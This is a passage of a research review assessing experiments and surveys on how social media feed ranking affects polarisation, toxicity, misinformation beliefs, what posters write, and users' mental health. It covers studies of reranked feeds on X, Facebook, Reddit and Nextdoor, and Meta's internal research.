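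Opinions on political issues changed only on X, and only when people switched the algorithm on. The Bluesky experiment partly tests whether this happens generally, because Bluesky's default feed is chronological, so many of the people who got the engagement-based feed were switching to a ranked feed. After eight weeks, the engagement-based group's views on abortion, immigration, gun control and three other issues were no more extreme than the chronological group's, with differences of about one point on a 100-point scale.

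Both findings can be right, because Brady and colleagues measured how extreme people's views were, whereas Gauthier and colleagues measured whether those views became more conservative. Bluesky's users also lean left, so its popular posts would mostly have matched what they already thought. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts to people of all parties, and those who weren't Democrats were more open to persuasion. Whether switching on a feed changes opinions may depend on whether it shows people arguments that are new to them and not too unwelcome.

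All these experiments also changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, so politicians, activists and journalists went on writing for the old algorithm. If a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, they might write differently, and even people who had always used the chronological feed would see the change. Assigning individuals at random can't measure that effect. To measure it, researchers would need to assign whole communities that have little contact with one another, or study a platform that changes its ranking in some countries before others.

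The experiments leave the role of cognitive bias largely untested. Someone who reads more posts by conservative activists and becomes more worried about immigration may be showing confirmation bias, or may have found an argument convincing on reflection. There is no correct level of concern against which to measure an error. The feeds also differed in topics, authors and popularity as well as emotional tone. To isolate a bias, researchers would have to keep the subject and source of the posts the same and vary only the feature that supposedly triggers it, such as outraged wording.

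Overconfidence would be easier to study. Guess and colleagues measured what people knew, but none of these experiments reports how people's confidence in their answers compared with their accuracy.

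## Field experiments that re-rank or remove posts

To test whether hostile posts in particular hold people's attention or turn them against the other party, researchers need to move or hide those posts and leave the rest of the feed unchanged. Most use browser extensions similar to those auditors use to copy feeds, but these extensions alter the page before it appears.

### Changing a live feed from the browser

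*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to these experiments, describes how researchers can reorder a feed without the platform's cooperation. When someone opens X, the site sends the browser a batch of posts it has already ranked. A browser extension intercepts the batch, a model gives each post a new score, and the browser displays the posts in the new order. Scoring takes time, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount. Otherwise people might use the altered feed less just because it loads slowly.

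The extension can push down posts that the platform sent, but it can't search the platform's other posts for better ones. It also doesn't work in phone apps. Suppose a user does 60% of her scrolling on a computer, where the extension hides 80% of hostile posts. If hostile posts are equally common on her phone, the extension hides only 48% of the total. As in the experiments with chronological feeds, other users' feeds and the incentives of people who post also stay the same.

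### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether platforms lose anything by hiding toxic posts. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, and used a browser extension to record their browsing for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them. A classifier estimated what share of human judges would call each item toxic, roughly meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, which came to 7% of posts, comments and replies.

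People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9.2% drop). They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose some of its audience to rivals that show them.

The 27% fall amounts to 2.3 fewer advertisements per user per day. At the US price the researchers cite, $6.72 per thousand views, Facebook would lose about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.60 a year, which adds up to a lot across a whole country. Advertisers might pay more to appear on a more pleasant site, but the researchers doubt that the increase would make up for the loss. On this evidence, Facebook profits from toxic content, whether or not anyone there intends to promote it.

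The experiment had no comparison group whose extension hid the same number of harmless posts. Time on Facebook fell by about as much as the amount of text did, so some people may have spent less time there because they had less to read, particularly in comment threads, which come to an end. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that Nyhan's experiment on like-minded content also departed from Facebook's usual ranking but did not reduce time spent. That experiment moved posts down the feed without hiding them, so the comparison only partly addresses the objection.

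The average toxicity of what participants wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. The researchers call toxicity contagious, but participants may simply have seen fewer insults to answer in kind. In a large experiment on an Indian platform, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found that users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, and only secondarily because they became less inclined to share toxic ones.

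### Why Nextdoor found no effect

Two much larger trials seem to contradict these results. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) worked with Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, to test two filters in trials of 100,000 users each. The first filter acted only after somebody had reported a comment, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second scored posts as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive ones by 95%. Neither filter changed how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how many offensive posts they wrote.

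Offensive posts were so rare in these trials that hiding nearly all of them barely changed the feed. In the second trial, about one in 1,700 of the posts that unfiltered users viewed met the filter's definition, as did about one in 400 comments. This scarcity weakens Grüning and Katsaros's argument that the 95% figure rules out a weak filter as the explanation. The trials are good evidence that a fairly civil platform can hide its worst posts without losing users. They provide little evidence about Facebook or Twitter, where the extension's looser definition of toxicity covered 7% of the text.

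### People who felt worse without toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) ran a later six-week experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. They hid toxic posts from some participants and random harmless posts from others, a comparison group that the earlier experiment lacked. Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 of a standard deviation and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding harmless posts had no such effect, so gaps in the feed can't explain the result.

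The researchers suggest that toxic posts often come from people the user knows, and that hiding them cuts the user off from what those people are arguing about. Hiding them did more harm to people who saw more posts from their peers, and almost none to people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics. People also rated their own morals less favourably against others' when they saw less bad behaviour, although the evidence for this is weaker. If this finding holds up, toxic feeds help users see themselves as better than others, whereas critics usually blame social comparison for causing envy.

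This experiment makes it harder to assume that people read toxic posts only because they can't help it, but one experiment of this size isn't enough to conclude that such posts are good for them.

### Moving partisan hostility up and down

"Toxic" can describe a football fan swearing at a referee or a voter calling for the other party's leaders to be jailed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) focused on the second kind in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the experiment in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

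In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X for ten days through a browser extension, which left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes were treated as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed. A parallel experiment inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

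| Difference from control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

(Warmth and emotions are on scales from 0 to 100.)

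Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth, about two degrees, to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. That comparison makes the change sound large, and the plausible range for the reduction experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were the cause. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

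Surprisingly, adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. The added posts may have been unusually prominent, or the true effects may differ more than the estimates suggest, since the margins of error are wide. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody has tested how long the change in warmth lasts.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that this experiment, unlike the Facebook ones, found an effect because it targeted animosity. Changing which side's posts people see, he says, often does little. His explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in platform, year and type of volunteer.

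### Five rankings over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on more platforms. They chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used the study's extension, which either applied one of the five rankings to their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or left the feeds unchanged.

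| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets on topics that matched the user's feed | −0.044 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved compassionate or reasoned posts up, and insults and outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate or reasoned posts up | Not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
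| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value | Not significant |

The bridging rule in Burton's laboratory feeds counted votes from the two sides, but here software judged the text.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 of a standard deviation. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points also include some cooling towards people's own party, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 points.

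The fall is statistically significant by the usual test, but the researchers had planned ten main outcomes, and testing ten unrelated outcomes gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The result is more believable because all five rankings had effects in the same direction.

The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, which could fill up to 15% of the feed with news, didn't improve knowledge. The test covered only five headlines per survey, so it could have missed modest learning.

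People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 of a standard deviation, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other party may be "just kind of a downer".

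Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. The researchers say they don't know why. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had become so infuriating that users found the altered feeds a relief. This fits Kleinberg's model, in which users eventually leave a platform that makes its content too hard to resist. One ranking, Diverse Approval, doesn't fit the pattern, because it reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms.

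### Whether a platform-wide change would do more

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The first of their three reasons is that the extension didn't reach phones. This is sound, but if the effect grows in proportion to exposure, it would still be small with phones included. It would rise from 0.027 to about 0.05 for someone who splits their time equally between desktop and phone, and to 0.09 for someone who does 30% of their social media use on a desktop, the minimum for taking part.

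Their second reason is that less polarised people share less polarising material, which would improve their friends' feeds. The fall in participants' own toxicity on Facebook and Twitter supports this. Nobody has measured how far the improvement would spread from person to person.

The third reason, that politicians and journalists would write differently if the ranking stopped rewarding outrage, has the most potential but the least evidence. Writers would adapt to whatever the software measures, which may not be what its designers intended. The team had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and on a live platform people would soon have learned to write longer comments to rank higher.

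A platform-wide change could well have a larger effect, but the experiment can't show how much larger, and the user experience might also worsen more. Users who disliked the new feed could also move to a rival. The team overstates the effects of an algorithmic change by calling them "permanent, and potentially compounding". A ranking can keep running indefinitely, unlike a one-off conversation or quiz, but nobody has checked which effects remain after it stops.

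### Ranking by chosen values

All these rankings rest on researchers' ideas of what is good for people. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) instead let users decide how strongly their X feed should favour or avoid each of 19 basic values, like those in the audit of what X promotes. Software then reorders the feed to match their choices.

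Across 188 feeds, the order of posts re-ranked by people's chosen values had an average correlation of only 0.06 with X's order. Any two posts kept their relative order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% in a random shuffle. People could tell which feed followed their chosen values when the two were unlabeled, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

That blind test shows that the controls work, which the low correlation alone does not, because a random feed would also differ from X's. The experiments tested whether people recognised their feeds, not what happened after weeks of reading them, so they don't show that people would be happier with these feeds or keep using them. A user could also choose values that fill the feed with less varied or angrier posts.

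### Engagement and provocation

Removing provocative content didn't cause engagement to collapse in any of these experiments, as it should have if engagement depended mainly on provoking people. The largest fall in time spent was the 9.2% on Facebook. In Piccardi's preprint, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the published version found slightly less time spent and fewer likes.

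Political posts drew more engagement than other posts in that experiment, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Some of the apparent appetite for hostility may therefore be an interest in politics. In Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), the psychologist Jeanne Tsai, one of the researchers, says that polarising posts "can just hijack their attention by making people feel bad". The experiment provides stronger evidence that these posts make people feel bad than that they hijack attention.

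Even when provocation raises engagement, it need not exploit a bias. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those shown more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers then asked how much money people would want to read similar posts in future. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one, and they found it less entertaining. This is close to what critics mean by exploitation, though the evidence on payment is only suggestive. But people wanted no extra money to read a post with swearing, and they found it more entertaining than the clean version.

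## Surveys and tracking data on false beliefs

Researchers can change a feed for a few weeks or months in an experiment, but critics worry more about how years of scrolling affect people's beliefs. If ranked platforms mislead people, those who use them more should believe more falsehoods. Surveys can reveal that pattern, but people choose how much they use a platform, and heavy users may differ from light users in many other ways.

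### Two panels joined to tracking records

In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) surveyed a panel of 1,400 Americans five times around the 2020 presidential election, and a second panel of 1,200 seven times about COVID-19 between December 2020 and June 2021. They also had tracking records from phones, tablets and computers of how much time 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

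Before each survey, the researchers found news stories that had recently drawn heavy engagement on social media and turned their main claims into short true or false statements. Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". They were then scored from 0 to 1 on how well they told true statements from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Someone who believes or doubts every statement scores 0.5. The average was about 0.75.

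Heavier use was not associated with a significantly lower score on any of the four platforms. The same was true of people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube more scored slightly better in both panels, and in the COVID-19 panel so did people who reported using Twitter more. These links disappeared when the researchers used the tracking records instead. The records are probably more reliable, because people are poor judges of their own screen time, but they can miss some devices.

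The analysis combined two comparisons. The between-person comparison tests whether people who use a platform more on average score lower than people who use it less. The within-person comparison tests whether the same person scores lower in periods when they use it more than usual. In simplified form,

score = *a* + *B* × (average use) + *W* × (use this period − average use)

where *B* is the difference between people and *W* is the difference within one person.

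Suppose Ann averages 60 minutes a day on Facebook and scores 0.70, while Ben averages 20 minutes and scores 0.78. Facebook might have misled Ann, but she might also have less education or less interest in the news. Now suppose Ann spends 90 minutes a day for two weeks and still scores 0.70. Her education hasn't changed, so it can't be masking or creating an effect, and the extra half-hour a day seems to have done no harm.

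The within-person comparison can detect only fast effects. If ten years on Facebook had slowly made Ann credulous, her score would be low in every fortnight. Only a comparison with Ben could show that damage, and it would also reflect every other difference between them. Li and colleagues also plotted scores against use and saw no clear relation, which makes a large, slow effect less likely. The plot could still hide such an effect if heavy users would otherwise have been better informed than light users.

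Earlier panels had similar results. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) found that using social media for political information slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans. Social media use had no effect on beliefs about Obama's opponent, and no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues in 2016.

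### Why time on a platform is a blunt measure

These studies are better evidence about social media as a whole than about ranking. The tracking records count an hour on Facebook the same way whether a person spends it on messages from a sister, a gardening group or conspiracy theories. More time on social media also exposes people to both more true news and more false news, so the effects on knowledge could cancel out.

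Most heavy and light users also had the same kind of ranked feed. Even if heavy users had scored much worse, the panels couldn't have separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the friends and pages people chose to follow. Nor does the lack of a link show that the algorithm had no effect, because people might have learned more from the same hour with a different ranking.

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform avoid the problem of heavy users differing from light ones. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook for a month became less accurate in their political knowledge. In 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured two kinds of knowledge separately and found that people who left Facebook knew less about current events but became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones. Facebook seems to have been supplying both news and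 falsehoods, so whether it makes people "better informed" depends on which kind of knowledge a survey tests. These experiments remove the whole platform, so they can't isolate the effect of its ranking.

### How much false content people see

Platform use may have little effect on false beliefs because most people see few falsehoods. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average, concentrated in a small group, and largely a result of people looking for it.

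Around the 2016 US election, 490 websites known for dubious stories accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. Fake news sites made up about 0.1% of the average American's media consumption, including television. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites. Yet Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

Budak and colleagues attribute this gap partly to large numbers being reported without a total for comparison. Posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but they made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Counting shares instead of views also exaggerates the problem. Among links publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

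The evidence that people seek this content out is weaker. When the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites, so their consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably fall, which is good evidence of demand. The figures for far-right videos on YouTube are more ambiguous. Links from other sites led to 41% of views, but 36% came directly after another YouTube video, and some of those viewers may have followed a recommendation.

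Studies of browsing records may also underestimate how much platforms contribute to visits to false news sites. Most attribute a visit to Facebook only if Facebook was the page immediately before it. Suppose a man follows a Facebook link to a partisan blog, and a link on the blog takes him to a false story. These studies wouldn't attribute his visit to Facebook, although he wouldn't have found the story without it. *Multi-Platform Referrers of Misinformation* (Dahlke, Moore and colleagues, 2026) simulated how the browsing of 1,240 Americans would have changed without each platform. The estimated effects on visits to misinformation sites were between 1.5 and more than 15 times larger than the usual method gives. The true effects depend on what people would have done without the platform, which a simulation has to assume.

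Website-visit data also leave out what people read without leaving a social media app. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured this exposure using Meta's records of all active American adults. Content from pages, groups and websites that had repeatedly published misinformation made up 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu.

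In the same data, the heavily exposed group looks less like a fringe. About 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content. On average, each saw about 13 times as much of it as a user outside the group. For the most exposed 2.5%, about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups came from untrustworthy sources.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment on nearly 16,000 consenting users, in which half saw about 70% less content from these sources for three months. The reduction didn't measurably change their belief in false claims or their ability to tell true claims from false ones, even among those who had seen the most of this content beforehand. But it removed only about three of 250 posts a day for the average Facebook user, and the estimates for the heaviest consumers are less precise.

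Rizoiu's main objection is that "rare" applies only to sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice. In January 2020, they published only about 300 checks of American content, though software then applied such verdicts to many copies. Sources they never examined counted as trustworthy. The experiment also overlapped with Meta's emergency changes around the election. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so exposure now could be much higher.

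### True stories that mislead

A count of falsehoods also leaves out accurate stories that mislead readers. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how such stories on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They multiplied each story's persuasive effect by the number of people who saw it.

To measure persuasion, researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and recorded how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that the vaccine was bad for one's health. The researchers used ratings from other participants and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links from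 the first three months of 2021, then combined those predictions with Facebook's view counts.

The basic calculation is

effect per user = (views ÷ users) × effect per view

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views among about 233 million American users, or 0.037 views per user. *Study*, a news article from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, reports that false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying views per user by this effect gives a reduction of about 0.06 points, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. They estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

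The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. It received 54.9 million views, or about 0.24 per user. If seeing that headline had only a third of the effect of seeing a false claim, the story would still have had twice the total effect of all the flagged links combined. The article said that nobody had established the cause of death, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

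In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content. That number is much less certain than the ranking of the two kinds of story, because the surveys measured intentions immediately after people read a headline. Adding up the effects across views also assumes that the tenth alarming headline persuades someone as much as the first, and that the effects last.

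Watts also worked on Budak's review, and the two findings are compatible. Flagged falsehoods were rare, at 0.3% of views of vaccine links, while misleading headlines were common. Researchers disagree about whether to call misleading headlines misinformation. The Pulitzer Center reports that the American Psychological Association used the *Tribune* story as a prime example of misinformation, while Brendan Nyhan considers a definition that includes such stories too broad to be useful.

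*Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2025) argues that misinformation is common enough to matter under a reasonably broad definition. *Misinformation is a symptom* (Altay and Mercier, 2026) replies that people accept false stories because of deeper problems such as polarisation and mistrust. *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026) answers that mistrust can make people believe false stories, which can then deepen the mistrust. Allen's experiments support a causal effect in one case, because participants saw randomly assigned headlines and their intentions changed.

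The case against recommendation systems depends less on the label than on whether readers came away with a less accurate idea of the vaccine's risk. Someone who fears vaccination because of one death is generalising from a rare case, much as the learners in the alien experiment generalised from the few categories they had seen. But Allen's group measured intentions, not estimates of risk. They also had no chronological feed for comparison, so it is unknown how many of the 54.9 million views the ranking added.

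### Whether false news spreads faster

The belief that social media favours falsehood comes largely from a 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They traced about 126,000 chains of retweets over 11 years, all about rumours that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. According to the summary in *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), false rumours reached more people than true ones, passed through more rounds of retweeting and took about a sixth of the time to reach the same number of people. The top 1% of false chains reached more than 1,000 users, which true chains rarely did.

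This finding was mainly about how people behave. Twitter showed posts in chronological order until 2016, so for most of the years studied, users spread the rumours by retweeting them, with little help from a ranking algorithm. A later analysis, *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, attributes the difference in spread to the emotions the rumours expressed.

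A story's total reach depends on how many separate chains it starts as well as how long each one is. *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023) points out that in Vosoughi's data the most popular true claims started more separate chains than false ones. If 500 people post a true story and each chain reaches 20 users, the story reaches up to 10,000 users. A false story with 50 chains of 100 users reaches at most 5,000, even though each chain is five times as large.

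Fact-checkers choose which rumours to examine, and they have little reason to check a true story that nobody doubts. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) instead used posts that ordinary users had chosen to check, and found that misleading posts drew fewer retweets than accurate ones. That sample is biased too, since users may mostly check accurate posts that are already famous.

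Results from other platforms are also mixed. On Facebook around the 2020 election, misinformation spread more slowly than other political content and relied on a small group of users to pass it on. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) attribute this partly to Facebook's aggressive moderation at the time. On a Taiwanese forum, posts containing vaccine misinformation averaged 2.33 reposts and accurate ones 2.39 (*The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers*). The finding that false news travels faster therefore holds for fact-checked rumours on Twitter before 2018 but does not apply generally.

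### What posters learn from the feed

The studies so far examine who sees or believes posts, treating the supply of posts as fixed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes what people post, and calls it a "selection environment". A politician who posts a careful explanation and an insulting exaggeration can see which one reached more people, and will probably write more posts like it. Rivals copy the approach, and people who won't adapt lose their audience. If sharing increases reach and people with extreme views share most, as in Germano's model, posters would learn to exaggerate.

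The most direct evidence concerns what political parties posted after Facebook changed its ranking algorithm in 2018. In internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, Facebook's researchers reported that European parties felt the change had pushed them towards negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The estimate covers only that party, and the parties had an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own attacks.

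Researchers have better measurements of how likes and retweets affect what people post. In 2021 William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that people whose outrage drew more likes and retweets tended to express more of it later. In their experiments, participants learned to choose outraged posts when those earned more approval. The experiments on sharing habits by Ceylan and colleagues suggest that behaviour learned through rewards can last after the rewards stop.

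None of this shows that ranking increases the supply of falsehoods in particular, since a negative or outraged post can be accurate. The algorithm's influence is also hard to separate from the audience's. Munger, a political scientist, argues that the largest effect of social media, by far, is audience feedback to the people who produce content. Posters would learn from likes even in a chronological feed. Ranking strengthens that feedback by giving popular posts extra reach, but nobody knows by how much.

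The experiments that switched individual users' feeds left writers' incentives unchanged, so their results would leave out most of such an effect. Suppose 2% of posts were misleading before a platform introduced ranking, and writers then adapted until 6% were. If an experimenter now gave some users a chronological feed, 6% of the posts they saw would be misleading, compared with 7% for users who kept the ranked feed. The experiment would correctly measure the effect of switching feeds as one percentage point, but ranking would have raised the share of misleading posts in users' feeds from 2% to 7%.

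Comparing heavy and light users has the same weakness. If newspapers write alarming headlines because those do well on Facebook, people who have never used Facebook will read them too. Budak and colleagues accept that social media could change what news producers publish, an effect their exposure figures wouldn't capture.

A platform could test the argument by randomising posters instead of readers. It could give a random group of willing users extra reach for accurate, measured posts, rank the others' posts as usual, and compare what the two groups write over the following months.

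## Evidence on social comparison, fear of missing out and compulsive use

Many complaints about recommendation systems concern people's feelings rather than their beliefs. Critics say that feeds make people compare themselves with flattering pictures of others, make them afraid to be absent while their friends are online, and keep them scrolling longer than they want to.

Social comparison, fear of missing out and compulsive use can all occur without a ranking algorithm. People mostly post the good parts of their lives, so even a chronological feed gives a flattering sample. Someone can fear missing out on plans that friends make in an unranked group chat. An endless feed can keep people scrolling whatever order the posts appear in. Ranking may make each problem worse by selecting the most enviable photographs or the most absorbing videos, but few studies of social media measure this added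 effect separately.

### Facebook before the ranked feed

The best evidence on social comparison comes from before Facebook ranked posts. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college over the next two and a half years. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) matched the date it reached each college with a national survey of students' health. They compared changes in students' answers at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet.

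Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 of a standard deviation, which the researchers estimated was about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The harm was greater among students who were more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and saw parties only in photographs. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

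Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, after it had finished spreading through the colleges, so ranking can explain little or none of this effect. Comparison with other people's profiles seems to have been enough to cause it. The study can't show how much harm a ranked feed of strangers' videos does on a phone, which is a very different product. The survey relied on students' own reports, so some of the change in answers might also reflect a greater willingness to admit distress.

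Small laboratory experiments point the same way. In one, listed in the appendix to Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues' *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 84 college women spent 20 minutes either browsing Facebook or researching ocelots. Concerns about weight and shape eased more among the women who researched ocelots. This experiment wasn't designed to test ranking either.

### Body-image content recommended to vulnerable users

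Researchers have looked at what the algorithm shows people who already worry about their bodies, to find out what it adds. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts for invented 13-year-olds in four countries. On each account, it paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. TikTok recommended eating-disorder content to one account within eight minutes. Like the tests of Instagram with new accounts, this test shows what the software can recommend, but not how many children get such a feed.

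Scott Griffiths and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million videos that TikTok had shown to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without. The first group's feeds contained 146% more videos about appearance, 335% more about dieting and 4,343% more that promoted eating disorders. The last figure means about 44 times as many, from a very low starting point.

The two groups differed much less in how often they liked such videos, so likes alone don't explain the selection. But TikTok also learns from viewing time, and someone with an eating disorder may watch a video to the end while wishing it hadn't appeared. If so, the software is counting a symptom of the illness as a preference, but the researchers didn't ask people whether they wanted each video. The comparison also can't show that the videos made anyone more ill, because the illness may have led people to the videos.

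Meta found a similar pattern on Instagram, according to an internal study that Reuters described in October 2025. Its researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what the teenagers had seen there over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of that content came close to promoting eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers couldn't tell whether the posts caused the bad feelings or unhappy teenagers sought the posts out. An experiment could test whether the posts are a cause by removing them from the feeds of a random half of the teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies.

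### What Meta's surveys asked

The best-known internal findings became public in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. In another, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

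Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. On eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it harmed. The company also pointed out that some of its studies involved as few as 40 teenagers.

These corrections are fair, but body image remains the exception, as a theory of social comparison would predict. A bigger weakness is that the surveys asked teenagers to judge what caused their feelings. A girl can know that she feels worse after half an hour on Instagram, but not how she would have felt after half an hour of watching television or talking to the same friends at school.

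Meta also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe a 2020 project with the ratings company Nielsen, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs say that Meta suppressed evidence of harm, while Meta says that the method was flawed because people who expected to feel better might report that they did. Meta's objection is reasonable, but it applies to every experiment of this kind because participants know that they have stopped using Facebook. Such experiments also cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

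### Paying for everyone to leave

Fear of missing out gives people a reason to stay on a platform they don't enjoy. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the demand for TikTok and Instagram depends on this fear. Their sample was more than 1,000 US college students, according to their policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

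The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They also asked how much students would need to be paid, or would pay, to have the other students at their university deactivate too. Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect how much they were paid and whether they had to deactivate.

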